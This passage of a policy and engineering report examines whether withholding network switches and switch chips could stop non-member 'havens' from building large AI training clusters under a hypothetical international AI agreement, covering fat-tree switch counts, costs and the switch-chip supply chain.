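# Withholding network switches and switch chips to limit AI clusters in treaty havens

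## What joins the chips in an AI cluster, and why might outsiders withhold it?

An AI cluster is a group of computers that work together on one artificial intelligence model. The arithmetic happens on accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia or Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Cables, network cards and switches join the accelerators. A switch is a box that takes in data at one of its many ports and sends it out at another, and the switch chip is the integrated circuit that does this forwarding.

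The United States already restricts exports of advanced accelerators, and several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit AI development itself. A country outside such an agreement could host work that the members forbid. The members might be able to limit that work by withholding switches, because without them the country could own many accelerators and still be unable to assemble a large cluster. No such agreement is in force and no country plays this role today, so the evidence so far comes from engineering studies of how clusters communicate and from written proposals.

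### Why one training run needs thousands of accelerators

Training a language model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make it up, using a large body of text. As a rule of thumb, this takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and gets about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 GPU that is still the common yardstick, peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, and Xu and colleagues assumed that a real run sustains 40% of that. At this rate, one H100 would need about 3,000 years to train the model. Finishing in 60 days would take 18,478 H100s, which is close to the more than 16,000 that Meta reported using.

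The deadline pushes the number of chips needed into the thousands. By the same estimate, about 102 H100s would have enough memory to hold the parameters and the bookkeeping data that training adds.

However, the work does not split into independent pieces. Meta spread each copy of the model over 128 GPUs. Groups of eight shared the calculations for each layer (tensor parallelism), and 16 such groups each handled a different stretch of layers in sequence (pipeline parallelism). Many copies ran side by side on different text (data parallelism). On the 60-day estimate, there would be 145 copies. At the end of every step, the copies must pool the corrections they have computed (gradients), or they would become 145 different models. Traffic within a copy is even more urgent, because GPUs that share a layer must combine their partial results before the calculation can continue.

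Engineers call these joint exchanges collectives. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026) reports that one training step typically involves hundreds of them, and counts 202 per GPU in a single step of a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The GPUs work in lockstep, so they all have to wait for the slowest one. At current network speeds, a transfer of a few megabytes to a few tens of megabytes takes roughly 100 microseconds, so even a brief delay on one path can leave thousands of GPUs idle.

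### One block of data, there and back

A block of gradients on one GPU first crosses the scale-up network, the very fast links that let a group of accelerators, from eight to several hundred or more, work almost as one machine. Nvidia's scale-up network is NVLink. In the company's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 GPUs, dedicated NVLink switch chips connect every GPU to every other, and each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth across both directions. The GPUs in this group add up their gradients, so only the sum has to travel further.

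The sum leaves the server through a network card. The card uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), a technique by which one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving the other machine's processor. From here on the data is on the scale-out network, which joins servers or racks into a cluster and usually runs on one of two technologies:

- InfiniBand comes from supercomputing and has RDMA built in. Nvidia's Quantum-X800 switches, a current product, run each port at 800 gigabits per second.
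- Ethernet is the everyday standard of offices and data centres, and many firms make equipment for it. To get RDMA on Ethernet, operators use a protocol named RDMA over Converged Ethernet, or RoCE. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X*, describe RoCE as the dominant choice in Ethernet-based AI clusters. Their own example, Nvidia's ConnectX-8 card, also sends 800 gigabits per second, which it can divide among four parallel copies of the network, or planes, at 200 gigabits each.

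The card cuts the data into packets and sends them to a first switch, the leaf. The leaf's switch chip looks up where each packet is going and passes it up to a second layer of switches, the spine, which passes it down to the leaf nearest the receiving server. That server's network card writes the data straight into memory. Groups across the cluster add up their sums this way. The total returns along the same kind of route, and the scale-up network distributes it to each GPU in the group before the next step begins. On test clusters of about a thousand GPUs, Khashab and colleagues measured a delay of 8 to 9 microseconds for all but the slowest 1% of traffic. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, but it gives the order of magnitude.

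A switch chip's switching capacity is the total rate at which it can forward data. The large chips now on sale have capacities of 51.2 or 102.4 terabits per second. A chip's radix is the number of ports it offers at a given speed, which is its capacity divided by the port speed. A 51.2-terabit chip can therefore serve 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second, or 256 ports at 200. The radix determines how many accelerators a given number of switch layers can join.

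The two networks carry different traffic because they differ in speed. At eight bits to the byte, an 800-gigabit card moves 100 gigabytes per second, a ninth of what NVLink carries in one direction in the GB200 cabinet. The gap matters most for GPUs that share a layer. Xu and colleagues calculated that in one exchange among eight GPUs running Llama 3.1, covering 8,192 tokens, each GPU must send about 470 megabytes. That takes at least 4.7 milliseconds through the card and about half a millisecond through NVLink, and the exchange recurs throughout the model's 126 layers. Designers therefore keep this traffic on the scale-up network where they can and use the scale-out network to pool gradients between copies of the model, which happens far less often. Scale-up links also have shorter delays, which Bonato and colleagues put at a few hundred nanoseconds, compared with microseconds for scale-out.

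### Havens, coalitions and a draft agreement

An AI haven is a jurisdiction that stays outside an international agreement limiting AI and hosts development that the agreement forbids. The coalition is the group of states that have joined the agreement and would refuse to sell to the haven. Both are hypothetical.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that strict oversight of cloud computing in one country could push risky projects to places with less scrutiny. They discussed export limits as one possible response but warned that this approach carried significant risks. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) wrote of a "compute haven" by analogy with a tax haven. He argued that states that regulate AI at home would have no reason to ship advanced chips to a place that undercuts both their security and their industry.

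The most detailed text for such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think that artificial superintelligence built with present methods could lead to human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted articles under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and halt dangerous AI development. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. They also argue that a halt by those two countries alone would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, so the draft gives much attention to states that stay out.

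Article II defines "AI hardware" as all computer hardware for training and running AI, including networking equipment as well as chips, power supplies and cooling. It also defines a covered chip cluster as any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. Members may keep covered clusters only in declared and monitored facilities. Chips count as one set if they share a site, if they are networked to work on a job together, or if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second. A single modern network card can send 32 times that much.

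Article VI, which covers sales, is narrower than the definition of AI hardware. Members must presume denial for sales of AI chips and chip-making machines to outsiders, and must require authorisation for other chips made on a 28-nanometre process or finer. Modern switch chips are much finer than that, so selling one to a haven would need approval, but the article does not name switches as goods to refuse. Other proposals are no more explicit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for AI agreements and lists export controls on accelerators, other chips and chip-making equipment, with no separate category for network equipment. It does list limits on bandwidth, but as a restraint on chips inside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues have the same use in mind when they note that, with the algorithms of 2025, slow cables would let a set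 of chips run finished models but not train new ones.

How much a refusal to sell switches would achieve depends on the size of cluster that a coalition wants to prevent. The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit under favourable assumptions. By the same arithmetic, 128 H100s would need three months, and one 51.2-terabit switch has enough ports to connect them all at 400 gigabits each. Withholding switches would therefore do very little to prevent a run of that size, since one smuggled switch could connect the whole cluster. But a run on the scale of Llama 3.1, nearly forty times larger, needs ports for many thousands of accelerators, and hence hundreds of switches.

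### The case for withholding switches

The argument for withholding switches starts with accelerators that have already been sold, because an embargo on chips affects only future deliveries. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the rest into 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million held by smaller firms or unidentified owners. If those 3.36 million were as fast as H100s, a haven that gathered one in 180 of them would have enough for the 60-day Llama run. It could buy them second-hand or in small lots through middlemen, or it might have imported them lawfully before the agreement came into force.

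On this argument, a haven with a stockpile of AI chips could not train a large model without a network to match, because the chips must pool their results at every step and an unconnected chip contributes nothing. Bonato and colleagues attribute roughly 20% of the cost of training frontier models to the network. By withholding that part, the coalition would make the rest useless for training large models.

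Few firms design the best switch chips. Nvidia controls NVLink and leads in InfiniBand, and a handful of companies, including Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco, design the largest Ethernet chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can govern AI through hardware, and gives concentrated supply as one of the main reasons. The argument was about accelerators, but it also applies to any other component that only a few firms can make.

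They also listed "compute caps" among their ideas for enforcement, meaning physical limits on networking between chips that would stop anyone from assembling too large a cluster. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated limits inside the accelerator itself as speculative, because no accelerator with such a restriction exists. He considered limits on cluster size achievable in the near term if they are imposed from outside the chip. Withholding switches is one of these outside limits, and it also works on accelerators that their makers can no longer modify.

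A haven that bought a complete, working cluster before the embargo would already have the switches. NVLink switch chips would be especially hard to withhold, since they usually come inside the server or cabinet with the GPUs. Withholding switches would mainly affect a haven that has unconnected servers, or one that wants to merge several small clusters or enlarge the one it has.

### What has to hold for it to work

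Refusing to sell network switches and switch chips would limit AI clusters in a treaty haven only if four conditions all held.

Withholding switches would work only if the coalition controlled the supply, so every country that is home to a capable switch maker would have to join, or at least go along. Belfield expects chip-producing states to take part in controls on accelerators, partly because a haven would undercut their own rules and partly because they would want to keep their own access to chips. Governments might or might not view switches the same way. China's role matters a lot. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, China helps to lead the coalition, so Chinese switches would be withheld too. If the coalition instead grew out of current American export controls, which target China, Chinese makers would be free to sell to the haven.

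A haven with a worse network could still train AI models, so what matters is how much slower the training would be. Bonato and colleagues modelled this for up to 4,096 GPUs and got very different results for different workloads. The running time of xAI's Grok-1 barely changed across a wide range of delays and bandwidths, while Llama 70B's depended heavily on bandwidth. Their figures are lower bounds on running time, so a real cluster could fare worse. On the other hand, they kept the pattern of communication fixed, whereas an operator stuck with a poor network would rewrite the software to suit it.

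A haven denied switches could look for substitutes. Because Ethernet is an open standard, it could turn to other makers or use larger numbers of older and smaller switches. It could also change the training method so that the accelerators exchange less data. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are at most about a fortieth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B, so they do not prove that a haven could train a frontier model this way, but he treats progress in such methods as a serious threat to any control on networking. He also found no published analysis of how much bandwidth a coalition would have to deny to prevent frontier training while leaving other large-scale computing alone.

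The coalition may struggle to enforce the refusal. Belfield says that controls on accelerators encourage smuggling, and controls on switches would do so for the same reason. Switches may also be harder to police than accelerators. A large order for accelerators is probably for AI or scientific computing, but a bank, a telephone company or any cloud provider may have an ordinary use for a 51.2-terabit Ethernet switch. The coalition would have to distinguish these buyers from a haven's front companies, or else deny modern switches to the haven's whole economy and to any trading partner that might pass them on.

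## How does the capacity of a switch chip limit the size of a cluster?

A haven that could not buy the newest switch chips could still build its network from older ones. Older chips have fewer ports, so the haven would need more of them, and the layout of the network determines how many more. The evidence here comes from published network engineering formulas, manufacturers' figures and descriptions of clusters that companies have built. None of it comes from a real attempt to limit a cluster's size by restricting its switches.

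### How many accelerators a fat tree can join

Operators usually arrange the switches of an AI cluster in a fat tree, a layered network in which every endpoint (one network port on an accelerator or its network card) can send at full speed to any other. Each layer of switches is called a tier, and a network of leaves and spines is a fat tree with two tiers. According to *Benchmarking Quantum Data Center Architectures* (2026), the purpose of the design is to get high bandwidth from many switches of moderate size, so that the builder does not have to pay for switches with a very large number of ports.

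In a two-tier tree of switches with k ports each (radix k), a leaf needs as much capacity going up as coming down to keep full speed, so half of its ports connect to endpoints and half to spines. If each upward port goes to a different spine, there are k/2 spines. A spine has nothing above it and can use all k of its ports to connect to leaves, so the tree can have k leaves. With k/2 endpoints on each leaf, the tree connects k²/2 endpoints, or 2,048 if the switches have 64 ports.

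In a tree with three tiers, the middle switches must also divide their ports evenly between up and down. A group of k/2 leaves and k/2 middle switches forms a pod, which serves k²/4 endpoints. Each switch in the top tier has one port for each pod, so there can be k pods and k³/4 endpoints, or 65,536 with 64-port switches. Every further tier multiplies the reach by k/2. The general formula for L tiers is therefore:

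- Largest number of endpoints = 2(k/2)^L

To count the switches, start at the bottom. N endpoints need 2N/k leaves, because each leaf serves k/2 of them. The leaves send N links upward, so every middle tier also needs 2N/k switches. The top tier receives N links too, but its switches use all their ports for them, so it needs only N/k. Adding up the tiers gives:

- Number of switches = (2L − 1)N/k

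*Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (Cano, Brinza and colleagues, 2026) gives equivalent formulas and the same limits for 64-port switches. A lower-capacity chip raises the number of switches a cluster needs because each switch has fewer ports, and because the whole network needs another tier once the cluster is too large for the existing tiers to connect.

### One cluster, four sizes of chip

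In June 2025, the American chip designer Broadcom announced Tomahawk 6, the first single-chip Ethernet switch with a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second, according to TechInsights' *Broadcom Tomahawk 6 Ushers in the Terabit Ethernet Era* (2025). Broadcom used a cluster of 131,072 accelerators, each with one 200-gigabit port, to show what the chip could do. The table applies the formulas to that cluster for Tomahawk 6 and for chips with a half, a quarter and an eighth of its capacity.

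| Capacity of each chip (Tb/s) | Ports at 200 Gb/s | Most endpoints in two tiers | Tiers needed | Switches at 200 Gb/s per accelerator | Switches at 800 Gb/s per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102.4 | 512 | 131,072 | 2 | 768 | 3,072 |
| 51.2 | 256 | 32,768 | 3 | 2,560 | 10,240 |
| 25.6 | 128 | 8,192 | 3 | 5,120 | 20,480 |
| 12.8 | 64 | 2,048 | 4 | 14,336 | 57,344 |

The last column is for network cards that divide 800 gigabits per second among four planes, which multiplies every number of switches by four.

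Going from 102.4 to 51.2 terabits per chip multiplies the number of switches by 3.3, because each chip has half as many ports and the tree needs a third tier. The next step down only doubles the number, because three tiers are still enough.

Broadcom's own comparison with 51.2-terabit chips is consistent with this. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* reports that the older chips need 3.3 times as many switches, 1.7 times as many optical transceivers (the modules that turn electrical signals into light for the fibre) and about twice the power. The transceiver figure matches the ratio of switch ports, since a three-tier network uses five per endpoint and a two-tier network uses three. It appears to leave out the transceivers in the network cards, which would lower the ratio to 1.5 if counted.

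The claim about power is harder to check. Broadcom's product manager told The Next Platform that optics use about 70% of the network's power. If so, power would fall by about half only if Tomahawk 6 draws little more than its predecessor. That has a precedent, since Byrne estimated in *Tomahawk 5 Switches At 51.2Tbps* that Broadcom's 51.2-terabit chip draws 500 watts, only 10% more than the chip it replaced, which had half the capacity. If Tomahawk 6 instead draws twice as much as its predecessor, the saving is nearer 40%.

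Broadcom also chose the cluster size that best suits its new chip. Two tiers of 512-port switches can join at most 131,072 endpoints, and a larger cluster needs a third tier. Below 32,768 endpoints, or between 131,072 and about four million, both chips need the same number of tiers, and the older one needs only twice as many switches.

### Why six older chips replace one new one

Engineers have a rule of thumb, which follows from the two-tier tree, that one switch chip replaces six from the previous generation. Suppose a builder wants a switch with 128 ports at 800 gigabits, which Tomahawk 6 provides on one chip, but has only 51.2-terabit chips with 64 such ports. Four of them can act as leaves, each with 32 ports facing outward and 32 facing inward. This gives the 128 outward ports, and the 128 inward ports connect to all the ports of two more chips, which act as spines. All six chips can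 sit in one box, which works like a single large switch from the outside. Data takes longer to pass through it, because it may cross three chips instead of one.

A haven could therefore make its own substitute for an embargoed switch from six older chips. Replacing every switch in Broadcom's example this way would take 4,608 chips, but a new tree designed for the older chips needs only 2,560. Matching a chip two generations newer takes eight leaves and four spines, for a total of 12 chips rather than 36 (six times six).

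### Building with less than a full tree

These counts assume that every accelerator must be able to send data to any other at full speed, all at once. Training doesn't usually require that, because separate copies of the model exchange data far less often than the accelerators within one copy. Designers can therefore use fewer switches by providing less bandwidth for traffic between copies.

The simplest way to build a larger cluster with the same switch chips is oversubscription, which means giving each leaf switch less bandwidth to the spine switches than to the accelerators. A leaf with 64 ports might use 48 for accelerators and 16 for spines, a ratio of 3:1. According to *RailX* (2025), a two-tier network wired this way connects 3,072 accelerators, compared with 2,048 for a full tree, but has a third of the bandwidth per accelerator between the two halves of the network. It also uses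 80 switches instead of 96, so the number of switches per accelerator falls by 44%.

Large companies have trained models on such networks. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) describes a Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs in eight islands, with full bandwidth inside each island and 7:1 oversubscription in the top tier that joined them. It also describes a possible InfiniBand network for 98,304 H100s, with four islands of 24,576 and the same 7:1 ratio in a fourth tier. Each switch would have 64 ports at 400 gigabits per second, or 25.6 terabits per second in total, which is a quarter of Tomahawk 6's capacity. An operator of such a network would normally run only data parallelism between the islands.

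One major firm went further, by their account, and trained across several InfiniBand islands joined only through its front-end network, the ordinary Ethernet that connects servers to storage and the internet. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives the typical speed of a front-end network as 25 to 50 gigabits per second for each GPU, compared with 400 on the main network. A haven could join islands in the same way, though larger models would put more strain on the links between them.

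Rail-optimised wiring reduces the load on the upper tiers without reducing the accelerators' bandwidth. In Nvidia's reference design, a pod has 32 servers with eight GPUs each. GPU number 0 in every server connects to the same leaf switch, GPU number 1 to another, and so on through eight leaves. Each set of GPUs with the same number is a rail. Two GPUs on the same rail in a pod are one switch apart, and much of their traffic never reaches the spines. Patel and Nishball point out that this lets the operator oversubscribe the spine tier. The eight streams of data from a server also leave through different switches, so they are less likely to collide.

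### Splitting the network into planes

A designer can also remove the upper connections between rails and give each rail its own network. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, and described the design in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Its InfiniBand switches had 64 ports at 400 gigabits per second, so one two-tier tree could join 2,048 GPUs. DeepSeek built eight such trees and connected each of the eight GPUs in a server to a different one. This gives a limit of 16,384 GPUs, the figure DeepSeek reports. At that size, the eight trees need 768 switches, while a single three-tier tree would need 1,280.

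The 16,384 figure is a theoretical limit. DeepSeek connected just over 2,000 GPUs and blamed "policy and regulatory constraints" for not connecting more. At that size, the V3 model trained at practically the same speed as on a network without separate planes.

DeepSeek's planes differ from the four in the table because each GPU uses only one of them. A GPU cannot reach a GPU on another plane through the switches alone. The data must first cross a server, over NVLink or the slower connections inside it, to reach a network card on the right plane. This adds some delay and makes the design depend on those links, but the network cards need no special features.

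With more capable network cards, every accelerator can use all the planes at once. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Microsoft do this in their largest training clusters. At 800 gigabits per port, a 51.2-terabit chip has only 64 ports, and three tiers can connect at most 65,536 accelerators. If each network card instead divides its 800 gigabits among eight 100-gigabit ports, the same chip has 512 ports, and two tiers can connect 131,072 accelerators in eight planes. The formula gives 6,144 switches for this, compared with 10,240 in the table. The older chip then needs twice as many switches as Tomahawk 6, instead of 3.3 times as many.

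OpenAI has used 51.2-terabit chips for its frontier training. Araujo and colleagues report a production job on 50,000 GPUs in a cluster built with these chips. If a coalition withheld only the newest 102.4-terabit chips, a haven could still buy switches that a leading company used for its recent models.

Planes help less with lower-capacity chips. At this size, eight planes don't reduce the number of switches if the chips are 25.6-terabit, because the network needs three tiers with or without planes. With 12.8-terabit chips, eight planes remove the fourth tier and reduce the number of switches from 57,344 to 40,960. Using more than eight planes would require network cards with more than eight ports, and *Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) takes eight as the practical maximum.

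The card must also spread its packets evenly over all the planes and put them in the right place in memory when they arrive out of order. DeepSeek's Nvidia ConnectX-7 cards could not do this fully, but the newer ConnectX-8 supports four planes. If the coalition withheld advanced network cards as well as switches, the haven would probably have to fall back on wiring like DeepSeek's.

Layouts other than a three-tier tree can need fewer switches. Wang and colleagues calculate that connecting about 65,000 network cards takes 5,120 switches in a three-tier tree, 3,072 in eight planes of two tiers, and 2,048 if each leaf connects directly to all the others in its plane, without spines. In *RNG* (2026), a flat network takes 45% fewer switches than a three-tier fat tree when both are oversubscribed 3:1. The design without spines has so far only been calculated, and it would need switches that can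 steer traffic around busy links. The fat-tree formula gives the number of switches needed for full bandwidth, and a haven that accepts less bandwidth could use fewer.

### What the extra tiers cost

Adding a fourth tier to a three-tier tree requires 40% more switches and 50% more cables between them. Cano and colleagues call the cost prohibitive at extreme scale, but they are judging what a commercial builder would pay. A government that badly wanted the cluster might pay it.

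For the network alone, Wang and colleagues estimate a cost per network card of $10,323 for a three-tier tree and $5,075 for eight two-tier planes, both with 102.4-terabit switches. These estimates use assumed prices, and part of the saving comes from the assumption that slower transceivers cost less per gigabit. Transceivers account for about 70% of the cost of the three-tier network. DeepSeek estimates a similar gap, at $7,500 per endpoint for three tiers and $4,390 for two.

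The extra cost is much smaller as a share of the whole cluster's cost. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) uses an estimate for Nvidia's H100 reference design, in which the network between servers accounts for about 19% of the hardware cost below 4,096 GPUs and 20% above that size, where a third tier becomes necessary. By this estimate, the third tier adds little more than 1% to the cost of the cluster. At DeepSeek's prices, the network's cost rises by 71%, which would make the whole cluster about 13% more expensive if the network starts at 19% of the total. The two estimates rest on different prices, so 1% to 13% is a reasonable range.

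Switches make up a small share of the cost of building an AI data centre. The broker Bernstein put them at about 3%, networking as a whole at about 13%, and GPUs at 39%, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

More tiers also use more power. Epoch AI estimates that in one of Nvidia's GB200 designs, computing equipment outside the servers, including switches, adds 14% to the servers' power draw. Even if the network used all of that extra power and a haven's older equipment doubled it, the total power used by computing equipment would rise by only 12%.

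The longest path through a tree network crosses three switches if the tree has two tiers, five if it has three, and seven if it has four. On one of the clusters that Araujo and colleagues tested, a tiny message took 5.1 microseconds through one switch and 6.5 through three. DeepSeek measured that the same two extra switches added 0.9 microseconds on InfiniBand and 2 on Ethernet. Going from two tiers to four adds four switches to the longest path, so it would add roughly 2 to 4 microseconds. This is a small delay for a transfer of several megabytes, which takes about 100 microseconds, but it matters more for short messages.

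Failures may be a more serious problem. Patel and Nishball calculated that if each link between a GPU's network card and its leaf switch fails once in five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 GPUs loses a link about every 26 minutes. Each tier of switches adds about one link per GPU, so at the same failure rate, a two-tier network would lose a link about every 13 minutes and a four-tier network every six or seven.

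Most of these additional failures need not stop the training run, because traffic can take another path above the leaf. OpenAI's clusters use a protocol called Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), which sends the packets of each transfer along many paths and stops using any path that loses packets. Araujo and colleagues found that faults in links between tiers had almost no effect on a large job, but when one transceiver at a leaf briefly cut its links to several servers, a job on 50,000 GPUs ran about 25% slower for a minute. A haven could read the MRC specification, which is published under an open licence, but it would still need network cards that support the protocol.

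### What a haven would need

A fat tree built from switches with a fixed number of ports, such as 64, can grow indefinitely by adding tiers (*Optimizing Network Topology Efficiency*, 2026). Four tiers of 64-port switches could join about 2.1 million endpoints, more than any single cluster needs today. So a coalition that withheld large switch chips but allowed small ones would make a haven's cluster more expensive without setting a hard limit on its size.

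Lower-capacity switch chips make a cluster more expensive because it needs more switches. A 60-day training run for Llama 3.1 405B, for example, needs about 18,478 H100s. At 400 gigabits per GPU, the formula gives about 217 switches with 102.4-terabit chips, or about 433 with 51.2-terabit chips in eight planes like DeepSeek's. Chips of 25.6 terabits would take about 1,440 switches in three tiers, and chips of 12.8 terabits about 2,890.

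The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the full capital cost of an eight-GPU H100 server at around $250,000, including its share of the network. At that price, the cluster would cost about $580 million. If the haven paid $40,000 for each 12.8-terabit switch, the price Wang and colleagues assume for a switch with eight times the capacity, all 2,890 would cost about $116 million. Chips three generations behind the best would therefore raise the bill by no more than about a fifth, not counting the additional optics and labour. An embargo might push prices higher, but old switches normally sell for less than new ones.

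A firmer limit would have to come from the total capacity of the switches a haven could obtain. In a full two-tier tree, every accelerator uses three switch ports, so at 400 gigabits per second per port it takes up 1.2 terabits per second of switching capacity. With three tiers it takes up 2 terabits per second, and with four it takes up 2.8. A coalition that knew how much capacity a haven had imported could estimate the largest full-speed cluster the haven could build. To reduce that cluster's size, the coalition would have to restrict older switch chips as well as new ones, and the haven could still connect more accelerators with the same switches by oversubscribing the network.

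Withholding switches cannot enforce a limit as low as the 16 accelerators in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, because two servers hold 16 accelerators and a few cables can join them directly. At 400 gigabits per accelerator, 192 switches of 51.2 terabits each can join 8,192 accelerators in two tiers, with 128 leaves and 64 spines. Companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft run supercomputers with many thousands of switches each, so 192 would be a small order. If the accelerators were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, the cluster would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than four days and could complete the Llama run in about four and a half months.

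## Who makes the switches, and who would have to refuse to sell?

Supplying a haven with 192 switches would involve several companies. A company such as Broadcom designs the switch chip, and a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) manufactures it. A packaging plant mounts the chip on a base with electrical connections. An equipment maker then builds the chip into a switch, which it sells to the user or a reseller.

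A coalition could try to block the order at any of these steps, which is easiest where few companies and countries are involved. The evidence comes from company announcements, trade journalism and market research about ordinary sales, and from one case of American controls on a Chinese company.

### Who designs the chips

Four American companies have announced Ethernet switch chips with a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second, the highest so far:

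- Broadcom has Tomahawk 6. Converge Digest's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6, the First 102.4 Tbps Data Center Switch* (2026) reported in March 2026 that the chip was shipping in production volume, nine months after its launch. Broadcom (2026) also lists two 51.2-terabit chips for other jobs: Tomahawk Ultra for scale-up networks, and Jericho 4 for joining data centres up to 100 kilometres apart.
- Nvidia has Spectrum-6. In March 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced that this chip and its newest NVLink switch chip, NVLink 6, were in full production.
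- Cisco has the Silicon One G300, which it announced on 10 February 2026. By October, Cisco (2026) was shipping the first switches that contain it and offering samples of the chip to customers. The company also planned to start shipping a 51.2-terabit version, the G302, before the end of the year.
- Marvell has the Teralynx T100. Marvell (2026) announced it in June 2026 and planned to send out samples within the quarter. The line comes from Innovium, a start-up that Marvell bought in 2021, and its 51.2-terabit chip, Teralynx 10, has been in volume production since 2024.

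Smaller designers are trying to catch up. In June 2025, The Next Platform expected Xsight Labs, an Israeli start-up, to have a switch chip capable of 102.4 terabits per second after Cisco, Nvidia and Marvell but before Huawei.

The companies disagree about how far ahead Broadcom is. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in June 2026 that Tomahawk 6 was still the only 100-terabit Ethernet switch chip shipping, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Nvidia had announced full production of Spectrum-6 three months earlier. Both statements could be true if Nvidia was making the chips but had not yet delivered them, though both companies have a commercial interest in their claims. If Tan was right, Broadcom could have kept the newest generation from a haven by itself in mid-2026, but not for long, since Cisco was shipping its first G300 switches by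 October.

No 204.8-terabit chip appears to be on sale yet. Tan said in June that Broadcom would "tape out" a 200-terabit chip that quarter, meaning it would send the finished design to the foundry. The Next Platform had earlier expected this generation around mid-2027. When Broadcom (2026) listed the products it would feature at an industry summit in October 2026, Tomahawk 6 was still its largest switch chip.

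InfiniBand and NVLink are simpler cases, because a coalition would mainly need Nvidia to refuse. However, The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026) reports that the company's March 2026 roadmap left out InfiniBand. The article takes this to mean that Nvidia expects AI data centres to choose Ethernet instead, and that InfiniBand development will continue for other users. Converge Digest reported that Nvidia's 2026 systems still work with both InfiniBand and Ethernet.

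NVLink is becoming more important on the same roadmap, because Nvidia plans to extend it beyond a single cabinet. The Next Platform calculates that a scale-up network could connect 1,152 GPUs in 2028, compared with 72 in today's standard cabinet.

### Nearly everyone depends on TSMC

None of the four companies manufactures these chips itself. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes Tomahawk 6 on its 3-nanometre process, the most advanced that any of these switch chips uses. It also makes the G300 on a 3-nanometre process, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Cisco's Silicon One G300 as the dominant AI networking fabric*. Morgan (2026), in *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100*, reports the same for Marvell's chip. TSMC makes the older 51.2-terabit chips, Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 and Marvell's Teralynx 10, on its 5-nanometre process.

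Nvidia relies on TSMC for packaging as well. Its newest InfiniBand and Ethernet switches can have their optical parts built next to the switch chip, which removes the need for separate transceivers. Converge Digest reports that these switches use a TSMC process called COUPE to stack the optical and electronic parts.

Restricting packaging is a less reliable way to stop the supply than restricting manufacturing, because a designer can avoid the most advanced kinds of packaging. Tomahawk 6 has a central piece of silicon that handles the packets, surrounded by four smaller pieces (chiplets) that send data in and out. Marvell put everything on a single piece that is close to the largest size a chip-making machine can print. Marvell's Rishi Chugh told Morgan that this reduces power consumption by 25%. However, a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Morgan counted 608 of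 the circuits that send and receive data in a photograph of the chip, which needs only 512. He took the extra 19% to be spares for faulty ones.

TSMC has considerable power over Broadcom's supply but would find it hard to use against one of Broadcom's customers. When TSMC delivers Tomahawk chips to Broadcom, nobody at the foundry can know which of them will end up in a haven. TSMC could stop supplying Broadcom altogether, but that would also cut off every country in the coalition.

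A foundry can more easily refuse a particular designer. Since 2020, American restrictions have forced Huawei's chip division, HiSilicon, to use the Chinese foundry SMIC. The Next Platform reported in June 2025 that SMIC was still limited to 7-nanometre processes, while TSMC was making Broadcom's new chip at 3 nanometres. A similar refusal could hold back a haven that designed its own switch chip, though few havens would have the engineers to design one.

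Production of the newest chips is also tight. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reported that on Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call, a J.P. Morgan analyst said he had heard that Tomahawk 6 was almost sold out for the following year. The Broadcom executive who answered praised the chip's success but neither confirmed nor denied that it was almost sold out. In the quarter that Tan discussed in June, the company took more than $30 billion of orders for AI chips of all kinds and shipped $10.8 billion worth.

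While demand exceeds supply, refusing a haven would cost Broadcom little, because it could sell the same chips to someone else. A haven with no existing relationship with Broadcom might also have to wait a long time for an order, even without an embargo. But scarcity also raises the price a middleman can charge, which makes diverting chips more profitable.

### Who sells the finished switches

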